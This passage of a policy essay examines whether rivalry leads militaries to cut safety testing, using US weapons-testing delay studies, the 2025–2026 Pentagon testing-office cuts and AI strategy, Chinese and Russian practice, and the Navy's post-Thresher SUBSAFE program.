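| Tests and repairs | 9 months | 0% | Yes |
| Tests, then fields the aid as it is | 4 months | 50% | Yes |
| Skips the test | None | 50% | No |

Skipping the test saves nine months on average, five of them because the fault goes unrepaired. If repairs took 20 months, skipping them would account for ten of the 14 months saved.

An army in a hurry can avoid most of the delay by running the test and fielding the weapon whatever the result, and it will at least know what is wrong with the weapon. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* explains that this choice lies with the executives who buy weapons. So if rivalry makes a state less careful, it may start accepting worse test results before it cuts any tests, which changes the first step of the race-to-the-bottom argument.

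Program managers may still prefer to skip the test, for a reason that doesn't depend on a foreign rival. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) notes that postponing a difficult test can help a program avoid scrutiny, since a bad result may raise doubts about whether it should continue. The army as a whole benefits from learning about a fault, even if that takes four months, but a manager whose program might lose its funding could be worse off.

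The time saved by skipping a test also depends on how soon the fault would have appeared anyway. If the Army had skipped the Shadow's test, it would probably have started losing drones within days and had to make the same repairs. By contrast, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, a test of the Miniature Air Launched Decoy, which imitates an aircraft to confuse enemy air defenses, revealed two kinds of failure that would otherwise have stayed hidden until the first day of combat. An air force that skipped this test could have kept the time it saved through years of peace. The temptation to skip tests is therefore greatest for safety properties whose faults would stay hidden longest.

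### How far to trust the delay studies

The operational testing office had a stake in how much delay was attributed to testing. Inside Defense reported that the 2014 study could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. The office might have been too quick to blame the weapon when a test went badly, or to count a problem as a fault when soldiers could have tolerated it.

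All the samples also consisted almost entirely of troubled programs. The 27 programs that DOT&E (2011) added to its first 40 had all exceeded legal limits on cost growth. Studying late programs can show why they were late, but not how often testing delays weapons in general.

The most important limit of these studies is that the office counted as delay only the time a program had slipped behind an earlier schedule. If a program planned from the start to spend a year on testing and did so, that year added nothing to its delay, even though an army would save that year by skipping the test. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the first four months in the example above, but a good deal about the ten months of repairs.

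DOT&E also claimed more in its 2014 report than its statistics support. It wrote that faults found in testing significantly affected the length of a delay, while problems in conducting tests did not. Its regression gives a p-value for each cause, which is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if there were none. Manufacturing and software development had the clearest link, with a p-value of 0.001. Faults found in operational testing had a p-value of 0.11, slightly above the office's own guideline of 0.10. Faults found in developmental testing and problems in conducting tests were both above 0.30. The regression is decent evidence that building the weapon takes longest, but it distinguishes the effect of faults from that of test problems much less clearly than the office suggested.

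A late program also doesn't always mean that soldiers are waiting for the weapon. The studies mostly measure delay to a formal decision on full-rate production, and the services often buy and use a weapon before then. The latest Patriot failed to meet all its key requirements in a 2002 operational test, and the Pentagon put off the decision, which was at least 17 years late by the 2017 draft. Meanwhile, the Army kept buying the missiles and took Patriot to Iraq in 2003, where it shot down two friendly aircraft. The decision on the MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.

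### The case that testing is a brake

Many officials in the armed services disagree with the testing office, and their complaints deserve more weight than the delay studies give them. Some told GAO that the office demanded more testing than necessary, without considering what a program could afford. Others said that approvals were slow, and that the office's junior staff sometimes agreed to a test plan that their superiors later rejected, perhaps just before a major deadline. The 2014 study counted problems with test resources, instruments and execution, so its definition could easily exclude months spent arguing over a plan.

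GAO looked into these disputes at Congress's request. Of the 454 programs that the testing office oversaw between 2010 and 2014, service officials named 42 that had disputes they considered significant. GAO studied ten of the worst. It found that the office had valid concerns in all ten, and that seven of the disputes had only limited effects on cost or schedule.

The other three disputes were expensive. The Navy did not want to put its new aircraft carrier through a shock trial, which sets off an explosive charge underwater near a ship, before the first deployment. The trial could have delayed the carrier by one to six months, and the Navy already had fewer than the 11 carriers that Congress required. The testing office replied that the shortage would last for years with or without the trial, and that an early trial could reveal weaknesses while later carriers were still under construction.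 The office also wanted an uncrewed ship to test a destroyer's defenses, because firing live missiles close to a crew is too dangerous. That would cost $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The third dispute, over the F-35, also involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

GAO's review is the best check on the Pentagon's own studies because GAO has no stake in the testing office's survival. But GAO relied on the military services to identify significant disputes, so it would have missed any program that accepted an excessive test without objecting.

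Operational testing usually costs little compared with the weapon. Gilmore reported that it added an average of 0.65 percent to the acquisition cost of 78 programs. The expense is harder on program managers than that average suggests, because it comes late in development, when most of the money has been spent. Testing also adds proportionally more to the cost of cheap systems and those that are destroyed in each trial. It added 5.1 percent for an $87 million missile upgrade and 4.1 percent for an $8.3 million helmet program, according to DOT&E. The percentage is likely to be high for small, expendable drones too.

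The better argument for hurrying is that a flawed weapon can be more useful than none. In 2013 the Army sent about 1,300 guided artillery fuzes to deployed troops, two years before the fuze passed its operational test. Early versions had worked only 63 percent of the time, but the Army redesigned the fuze and retested its reliability before sending it. This case is close to the middle row of the table, except that the Army had already repaired the worst faults.

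Early fielding went less well for Spider, a networked munition that replaces older land mines. Its developers had checked that it met its technical requirements but paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate it, and soldiers in operational tests could not. The Army fielded 66 systems in 2009 to meet an urgent request, and units reported only limited use.

### Faster tests that are no weaker

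Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who cut the testing office's staff in 2025, has also ordered less oversight of testing to get weapons to soldiers sooner. He is right that American weapons take too long. In 2025 GAO found that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programs, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. According to GAO, programs begin with unrealistic plans, and the tests expose those plans late, when changes are hardest. GAO compares the tests to a "canary in the coal mine" and doesn't mainly blame them for the delays.

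GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers from the start, run many short tests as the design changes, use digital twins (virtual copies of a product) and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for the large programs that take up most of the money mostly did not.

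Some of the wasted time GAO describes could be saved without cutting trials or making them less demanding. Air Force officials said testers traditionally didn't share their findings until somebody signed the final report, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs. Sharing results immediately would save that time, and spending more on test equipment would also reduce delays. The air-launched decoy had to wait for the only American range with the right electronic warfare equipment, and a shortage of qualified staff there held up its data for more than two months.

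Better statistics can also shorten a test. DOT&E found that replacing a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a shot hit, with a continuous one, such as distance, could cut the number of trials by half or more. Careful analysis can find more faults in the same data. A Navy helicopter's targeting system seemed to meet its requirements when analysts averaged all its results, but a fuller analysis showed that it failed badly under one set of conditions.

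Early testing also seems to reduce delays. In a 2020 assessment, GAO found that schedules grew by about 13 percent in programs that tested a complete prototype before settling the design, compared with about 43 percent in programs that didn't. Well-run programs may be more likely to build early prototypes, so testing may not explain the whole difference.

Substitutes for realistic trials can miss faults. Engineers first tested a new warhead for the Hellfire missile by firing it from an air gun without its full explosive train. The warhead then failed to detonate in a flight test because of a fault the air gun could not have revealed. A digital twin of a battlefield could similarly miss faults in a targeting aid if its developers didn't think to include the enemy's decoys.

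The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have required programs to explain how they would get continuing feedback from users. As of March 2026, GAO listed all 13 as open, and some of the new policies were not due until January 2028.

### Models that are replaced every few months

These records mostly concern aircraft, ships, missiles and radios, which take years to design and build. A six-month test adds about 4 percent to a 12-year program. If developers replace an AI model every six months, the same test would take up the whole time that a model is current. The delay studies leave out planned test time, which could therefore matter much more for AI.

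The closest comparison in the studies is a software upgrade for the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, which finished operational testing about 18 months late. The test stopped for 11 months after testers found two software faults. One fault brought the software close to dividing by zero, which made the missile move wildly just after launch and endangered the F-16 carrying it. Even with software, much of the delay came from a fault that nobody would have wanted to leave unfixed.

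Developers may be able to fix a fault in a learned model by retraining it in days or weeks, but retraining can also change the model's behavior in unrelated situations. Testers then have to repeat much of their work. Testing could therefore take longer than repairs, the reverse of what the Pentagon found for older weapons. In that case, the first step of the race-to-the-bottom argument would apply to AI more or less as originally stated, because skipping the test would save a lot of time even when the model had no serious fault.

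But an army doesn't have to field every new model. Suppose a new one appears every six months. An army that fields each model immediately always has a model less than six months old. If it tests each model for three months first, its fielded model is between three and nine months old. If testing takes a year and the army can test only one model at a time, its fielded model is between one and two years old. A second test team would reduce the maximum age to 18 months.

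A three-month delay would do little harm for most uses of a targeting aid, but a delay of a year or two might matter if models are improving quickly. The length of the delay depends largely on how many testers, ranges and opposing teams the army will pay for. The Navy already struggles to find enough ships and targets to test weapons that arrive once in a decade, and new models every six months would make the queue much longer.

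## Are armed forces now trading testing for speed?

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which publishes far more about its weapons testing than China or Russia. Since May 2025, Pentagon leaders have cut most of the staff who oversee operational testing and ordered their forces to field AI faster. They have said publicly that they accept more risk in exchange for speed. It is harder to establish whether pressure from a foreign rival led to these decisions.

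### The testing office loses most of its staff

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended all contractor support within seven days. The office then had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

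By January 2026 the number of authorized posts had recovered to 45, but unevenly. According to GAO, the cyber program was back to nine of its former 10 posts, while the group that oversees land weapons had five of its former 19. Military Times (2026) reported that the reorganization also abolished a directorate for emerging technologies, which would have been well suited to work on testing AI.

The office's oversight list shrank too. It held between 237 and 266 programs a year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. As part of that drop, the office removed 94 programs from its website on August 7, 2025, two days after the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the list held 251, according to her office's *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*.

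Although the list is shorter, each person has more work. The office used to have about two programs for every authorized civilian post, and now has nearly four, with 173 programs and 45 posts. In June 2026, GAO reported that staff were overseeing more programs than before, some in fields they didn't know. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped the contract with the company that held it.

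The office's loss of seniority may matter as much as having fewer staff. Its deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general when they argued with the armed services about a test. Ordinary program staff now fill those roles in addition to their own jobs.

GAO also worried about the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that lets the services skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs, and its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. But Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, so coverage was evidently thin before Hegseth's cuts.

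These figures show less oversight, but not necessarily less testing. The services run the trials themselves, and some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cut might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify a weapon that had.

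The services may find faults without outside help when they want to, but the office that can insist on testing when they are reluctant, as the Navy was about its carrier's shock trial, is now much weaker.

### A 30-day deadline for new AI models

Hegseth described the trade-off in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. He reasoned that soldiers are in danger when they have to fight without the best equipment, so some untested equipment may be worth having.

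The Department of War (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI in a strategy memo that Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. He wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo contains these deadlines, among others:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Justify any refusal to share data with the Pentagon's AI office | 7 days |
| Deploy the latest commercial AI models | 30 days after public release |
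| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 90 days |
| Put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services | 180 days |
| Have users demonstrate the seven leading projects | 6 months |

Hegseth set no comparable target for testing. The phrase "test and evaluation" occurs once, in an ambiguous sentence about eliminating "blockers". The sentence could mean removing whatever delays testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or treating the tests themselves as the obstacle. The second reading seems more likely, because the sentence ends by referring to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

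The 30-day deadline is the clearest threat to testing. At 20 field trials a week, testers could run about 85 trials in that time. If every trial succeeded, they could be 95 percent confident that the model works at least 96.5 percent of the time, which still allows for as many as one failure in every 29 uses. That may be good enough for an assistant that drafts travel orders, but it would be a poor basis for trusting a targeting aid. The memo covers many uses of the first kind, since it aims to give three million staff access to AI.

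A developer could give testers a model before its public release, or testers could check only what had changed. Hegseth's memo leans instead toward fielding the model, collecting feedback "within days not years" and correcting it. This works well for faults that users notice, but it does little for hidden safety properties unless someone deliberately creates the conditions that reveal them.

There is still a decent argument for the deadline. Hegseth wrote that new models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, an army that spends a year testing a new model spends that year relying on an older, worse one. Whether adopting the new model sooner makes the army safer depends on which faults it fixes and which it introduces, and nobody can know that without testing it.

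The memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. Congress requires operational tests of major weapons before full-rate production, so the board can't waive those. It presumably could waive the Pentagon's own manuals, which contain most of the detailed rules for testing AI. So testing has less legal protection for the software that Hegseth most wants to speed up than for ships and aircraft.

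Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy measures success by how quickly the military adopts technology rather than by how well that technology works. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on its mission. But he asked for monthly reports to his deputy that include a focus on the speed measures, and people tend to prioritize what their superiors regularly review.

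A memo is evidence of what leaders want, but it doesn't show that any unit has fielded a model within 30 days, or which tests the unit dropped to do so.

### The office for responsible AI

The Pentagon has a separate division for making AI trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes "Responsible AI" as the department's approach to ensuring that systems are safe and lawful, with the aim of adopting them faster. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization.

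Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, adds that 29 of the program's 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with.

The dates don't support blaming the January strategy for this. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office and started again under him, five months before he issued the strategy. Officials attributed the gap in meetings to other priorities, including work on a set of generative AI tools. Empty posts could reflect hostility to the work or the trouble any government office has in hiring AI specialists.

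GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had set up an oversight body or taken steps toward one. But in four cases respondents said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI, so these 10 can't show how common the gaps are. They do suggest that some of the gaps exist because safety work was never done, not because competition led the department to cut it back.

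### The test reports leave public view

By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon's testing office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Reading them there now requires a military access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

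In this case, at least, the Pentagon directly gave rivalry as its reason for removing the reports. The worry is reasonable for future reports but less convincing for 25 years of old ones, which any competent intelligence service would have saved long ago. The removal was also careless if secrecy was the aim. POGO, a watchdog group that republished the reports, found that the documents were still on the same website on August 17 and only the links were gone.

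Hiding a report leaves the test itself unchanged but makes it harder for Congress and the public to find out whether testing is getting worse, at a time when the office's staff are warning that it might. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected on these grounds in an August letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth justified the staff cuts mainly by citing duplication, and he named no rival state. In the May 2025 memo, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the testing office, and that these affected the department's ability to get the best weapons to soldiers quickly.

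He also expected to save more than $300 million a year, roughly four fifths of what CBS News reported the office cost in fiscal 2025 (about $377 million). The savings would be about 0.03 percent of the Pentagon's total budget for 2026. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more than the cuts save. This is plausible, since repairs usually cost more once a weapon is in production, but it will take years to check.

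When Senator Mark Kelly asked about the cuts, Hegseth attributed them to "years and years of delays" caused by redundant decision-making, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon's own studies trace delays mostly to faults in the weapons, though they could have missed some of the delays he meant. The department had given Congress no analysis to support the cuts as of May 2026 and had missed a legal deadline to report on their effects.

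The danger of falling behind appears mainly in the AI strategy. Even there, Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in bringing AI into its forces and must build on that lead. A leader can still have reason to hurry if its lead is small, as in the costly-safety race model, but Hegseth didn't say how large the American lead was.

### Did rivalry cause the cuts?

The Pentagon cut staff almost everywhere in 2025, shedding 78,000 employees, more than 10 percent of its civilian workforce, with little analysis of the effects, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review that preceded the testing memo. But the testing office lost 76 percent of its authorized civilian posts, a far larger share than the Pentagon as a whole, so the general cuts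 can explain only part of its reduction.

A domestic dispute might explain the difference. At the end of April 2025, the office put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, on its oversight list, and Hegseth ordered the cuts about a month later. Bertrand reported this sequence in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, citing several officials. Sources told Military Times, in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025), that the office's plans for Golden Dome were part of the reason for the cuts. The Pentagon's chief spokesman told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

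The timing supports the officials' account, but only weakly, because the administration was cutting offices every week that year. If they are right, the motive was to protect a favored project from bad news. Rivalry is an indirect factor, since Golden Dome is meant to stop foreign missiles, but a government that feared those missiles would want to know whether its defenses worked.

Impatience with testers is also much older than competition over AI. Allies of the weapons industry in Congress tried to abolish the office in the defense bill for fiscal 1996, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The Soviet Union had collapsed about four years earlier, and the United States had no rival of comparable strength. That attempt failed, as did one for fiscal 2015 that would have told the office not to "unnecessarily impede" programs. The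 wish to weaken the office therefore doesn't depend on a strong rival, though a rival may have helped its opponents succeed this time.

Ideology explains some of the AI strategy but not much of the rest. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism", Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" and demanded models free of usage limits that might rule out lawful military applications. An official who regards responsible AI as a political project has little reason to fill its empty posts. It is hard to see an ideological reason to oppose trials of missiles and radios, apart from a general dislike of bureaucracy.

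The influence of commercial pressure is clearer. In the memo, Hegseth described the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector. His 30-day deadline runs from the day a company releases a model, regardless of what China has fielded. He also made quick delivery a primary criterion for buying models. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, who now oversees the Pentagon's AI office, has stressed that the department has historically used too little AI. A military could reach that conclusion by comparing itself with American companies, even if it had no foreign rival.

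Rivalry explains the AI strategy better than it explains the cuts to the testing office. Hegseth called military AI a race, and in one passage an "AI arms race", and gave this as his reason to accept more risk. Officials do sometimes use a rival as an excuse, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue AI companies do, but a decision-maker's stated reason is still some evidence of his motive. For the testing office, the reasons given in the documents are duplication, savings and delay, and press reports suggest that Golden Dome was a factor. A reasonable reading is that fear of rivals helped set the pace for AI, while the cuts to the testing office had mostly domestic motives.

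The two decisions may have a greater effect together than either would alone. An army that has to deploy models within a month needs strong independent testers to tell it which ones can wait, and the Pentagon had already weakened its own testers.

### What Chinese military writers say about untrustworthy AI

If American haste is part of a race to the bottom, China should show signs of haste too. Much of the Chinese writing that outsiders can read is cautious. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. Many of the writers doubted that the technology could be relied on, and thought the Chinese military lacked the data and networks to use it well.

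Official Chinese policy uses similar language. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government called on all countries to make the technology safer and more reliable, improve their ability to assess its safety, and keep weapons under human control. New Chinese regulations on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022, describe a sequence of performance tests, operational tests in realistic conditions, and further assessment once a weapon is in service. As written, this system resembles the American one, and China was building it up three years before Hegseth cut the American testing office.

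None of this shows how carefully China tests. A position paper is partly diplomacy, and a government can recommend caution to everyone without changing its own practice. The researchers and officers who wrote the journal articles may have no say over what the military fields, and those who complain that Chinese AI is unreliable may want a larger research budget. In 2023 the Chinese department that buys weapons asked the public to report corruption in its purchases since 2017, which suggests that China's leaders didn't fully trust their own procurement system. Corruption can ruin a test as thoroughly as haste can, even when there is no foreign rival.

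There are also reasons to think China's caution is sincere. The Communist Party highly values its control of the armed forces, so its leaders have a political motive to distrust a weapon that might act on its own. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so realistic trials are more valuable to its commanders, who can't count on combat to reveal what their tests missed. But this lack of experience could instead make leaders less cautious, if they hope AI will make up for officers who have never been in battle.

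### What Russia has done

Russia provides better evidence of what armed forces do in practice, mostly because it has been fighting. Its forces tried out the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, in Syria. In 2018 a Russian military researcher reported that operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The army formally adopted the vehicle in January 2019, after the manufacturer said it had corrected many of the faults.

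This is close to the case in which an army runs the test and accepts a poor result. Russia looked for the faults, and one of its own researchers described them to an audience. But the vehicle was remote-controlled, so it is weak evidence of how Russia tests software that chooses targets.

In Ukraine both sides try new drones in combat and change them within weeks. Some of these drones can follow a target after losing contact with the operator. When one fails at this, the army usually loses only the drone, so it risks little by testing at the front, though anyone else the drone hits is harmed. The pressure to hurry comes from the enemy across the front line and would be much the same even if the Pentagon had doubled its testing staff.

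### Is either side responding to the other?

Good evidence of a race to the bottom would show that one state tested less because it believed a rival was doing so or soon would. A leaked Chinese order that cited Hegseth's 30-day deadline and shortened trials to match it would be close to ideal, as would a Pentagon memo canceling a test because China had skipped one on its own system.

There is no public evidence that the United States or China has changed its testing in response to the other's. Hegseth's strategy refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" without naming a country, and it contains no claim about how any of them test. GAO wrote in October that adversaries are investing heavily in AI, but that concerns how much they buy. China's known testing rules and most of the cautious Chinese writing predate the American cuts, so neither can be a response to those cuts.

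The lack of evidence counts for less than it might, because a military would keep such decisions secret and the strategy is less than a year old. States can also race on fear alone, as Delaware did in Cary's account of corporate law, and the American strategy could be an example. If so, it shows only one state's part in the process, and evidence that China or Russia has lowered its own standards in response is missing.

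China might also see no reason to cut its own testing in response. American cuts put pressure on a rival only if the rival thinks the cuts will produce working weapons sooner. A Chinese general who reads that the Pentagon has lost most of its test overseers may conclude that American AI will fail more often in a war, and may decide to keep testing and study how to exploit its faults.

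## Why did the US Navy tighten submarine safety during the Cold War?

The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear submarines against each other for more than 30 years. During that competition, the US Navy made its safety standards much stricter after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, while Soviet submarines went on having serious accidents. The race-to-the-bottom argument therefore doesn't always hold, because two hostile powers can build the same dangerous weapon without both letting their safety standards slide.

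### The loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, less than six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy had designed it to hunt Soviet submarines. It could dive to 1,300 feet, compared with 700 for other American submarines built since the Second World War, according to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis.

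*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given as testimony to Congress, sets out the Navy's account of the sinking. About 3,000 of the boat's pipe joints, sealed with a silver alloy, had to withstand full sea pressure. During the last overhaul, the shipyard tried ultrasonic testing on 145 of them, on condition that it didn't delay the boat. About 14 percent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then shorted electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked the compressed air needed to empty the ballast tanks and bring the boat to the surface.

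Callaghan (1987), in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, asked the Thresher's first captain why the ultrasonic tests had stopped. He said the people in charge of the overhaul had agreed that they couldn't finish on time if the tests continued. An admiral from the Navy's shipbuilding bureau told Congress that it had "moved too fast and too far" in improving the submarines' fighting abilities, and that safety had not kept pace.

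The submarine case fits the race-to-the-bottom argument better than the V-22 does, because the United States had a rival, the Soviet Union, that was building submarines quickly. But it doesn't show how much of the Navy's hurry was a response to that rival.

The U.S. Navy still says that the inquiry couldn't conclusively determine why the submarine sank. An acoustics expert who advised the inquiry didn't find the sounds that major flooding should have made. Callaghan thinks this uncertainty made the reforms broader because, with no single known fault to fix, the Navy had to review how it designed, built, repaired and operated all its submarines.

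### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) less than two months after the sinking. It covers only the structures and equipment that keep water out of a submarine and allow it to return to the surface. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

Within those limits, SUBSAFE requires "objective quality evidence", such as a signed record of each weld, part and test. If the record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, no matter who did it or how well. Some records go back to the smelting of the metal, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command. Anyone who opens a certified system for repairs has to document the work and show that the system again meets the standard.

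Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, three separate offices must agree that it is ready. One sets the technical standards and decides on exceptions, another manages cost and schedule, and the third runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. Any of them can stop the certification, so a manager who is running late can't waive a standard alone. This is close to the division of jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports.

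Auditors examine both individual submarines and the organizations that build and repair them, including Navy headquarters. Many designers and senior managers ride on sea trials, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. In annual training, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The Navy also restricted how deep its submarines could dive until they had received the required safety work. The USS *Scorpion*, for example, was limited to 500 feet instead of its usual 700. The limit gave commanders a reason to want the work done, because they would notice the lost depth even though they couldn't see a weak pipe joint.

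### The cost, and the loss of the Scorpion

*Submiss* (Bradley, 1999) reports that by early 1967 the Navy had spent over $500 million on SUBSAFE and expected to need at least $200 million more. The total comes to roughly $9 million for each of the 80 or so submarines involved, less than half the price of a standard overhaul. The lost time was harder to accept, since a Navy study found that the average submarine spent about 40 percent of its time in overhaul.

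The safety changes also delayed new submarines. In *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a collection of memories from people who served at the time, one sailor cites a 1963 estimate that the changes would hold up new missile submarines by five months. Another recalls that the builders of the USS *Flasher* cut it in two and added a 13-foot section, partly to make room for more compressed air.

In 1966, with a war in Vietnam and the Soviet fleet growing, the Navy looked for ways to get submarines back to sea sooner. It tried a shorter overhaul on the *Scorpion*. The work took eight months instead of almost two years and cost $3.2 million, including $2.3 million for the reactor. The *Scorpion* came out without a working emergency system for emptying its ballast tanks, and the Navy didn't expect to certify the submarine fully until 1974. It sank in the Atlantic on May 22, 1968, with 99 men aboard.

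Bradley suspects that water entered the *Scorpion* through the trash disposal unit and that a submarine in better condition might have recovered. A former *Scorpion* officer, in Proceedings' *Re* (1998), dismissed an article by Bradley on the subject as largely speculation. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that the SUBSAFE safety program would not have addressed. Navy historian Cox (2018) writes in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that investigators never settled on a cause, although the initial inquiry listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes.

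Whatever sank the *Scorpion*, the decision to postpone its safety work is good evidence of competitive pressure. In 1967 the Navy's top officer told a congressman that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes meant deferring part of the safety work to shorten an overhaul. The Navy knew what work it wanted but put it off because it needed submarines at sea. But it kept a limit on how deep the *Scorpion* could dive, so it gave up some performance as well as some safety. In internal memos, the Navy also mentioned a shortage of skilled workers and the political embarrassment of having so many submarines in dock, so competition with the Soviet navy was only one of several pressures.

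### Did SUBSAFE make submarines safer?

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has since lost only the *Scorpion*, and it has never lost a submarine with full SUBSAFE certification.

This comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it was, because most of the 16 losses happened before 1946. Cox lists three submarines in active service that sank between 1946 and the start of SUBSAFE. One had a battery explosion, another was in a collision, and the third was the *Thresher*. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about seven more over the next 40 years. The improvement looks real, but SUBSAFE can't explain all of it because the program doesn't cover battery fires or collisions.

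In 2005 the USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One crew member died, but the submarine was able to surface, which is one of the abilities SUBSAFE is meant to protect.

### Complacency and falsified steel tests

In the mid-1980s, Navy reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The *Thresher* inquiry had made almost the same complaint about the Portsmouth shipyard in 1963. Competition with the Soviet Union was also intense in the 1980s, but the reviewers blamed the long run without accidents, which suggests that standards can slip for reasons unrelated to a rival.

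Some companies also found ways around the rules. A former SUBSAFE official recalls in *USS Thresher Lest We Forget* that one major shipbuilder arranged contracts through a different Navy office to avoid audits. The Navy responded in 1996 by requiring every organization that did SUBSAFE work to be authorized.

The most serious known failure was at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made steel castings for submarine hulls. Its head metallurgist falsified strength and toughness tests on at least 240 batches between 1985 and 2017. She told investigators she thought it was stupid to require some tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and she pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Nobody has reported a hull failure as a result, but the Navy had to spend more on checks and maintenance.

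A false record that meets the standard looks exactly like a true one, so auditors who only read the records will miss it. When Sullivan told Congress in 2003 how carefully the Navy documented its submarines, the foundry had been sending false results for about 18 years. The steel's toughness may matter only in a collision or an attack, so the submarines' good record at sea is weak evidence that the steel was sound. Repeating a sample of the foundry's tests in an independent laboratory would have been a much better check.

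### Soviet accidents

The Soviet navy had many more accidents than the five in this table, but these are among the best known. The figures come from Cox, except those for K-19.

| Submarine | Date | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-19 | July 1961 | Reactor lost its coolant | 8 within weeks, from radiation |
| K-27 | May 1968 | Radiation leak from an experimental reactor | 9 |
| K-8 | April 1970 | Fire, then sank with men who had gone back aboard to save it | 60 |
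| K-219 | October 1986 | Fire and explosion in a missile tube, later sank | 6 |
| K-278 | April 1989 | Electrical fire, then sank | 42 |

These accidents killed 125 people, fewer than the 228 who died on the *Thresher* and *Scorpion*. The two navies differed more clearly in their number of accidents. *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) found credible reports of 35 serious events on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships, compared with 5 on American ones. Ølgaard warned that some of the information could be wrong, since navies play accidents down and their critics may exaggerate them. Callaghan estimated that the whole Soviet submarine force was about three times the size of the American one, which would explain only part of the sevenfold difference. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* also describes the Soviet and Russian accident rate as much higher.

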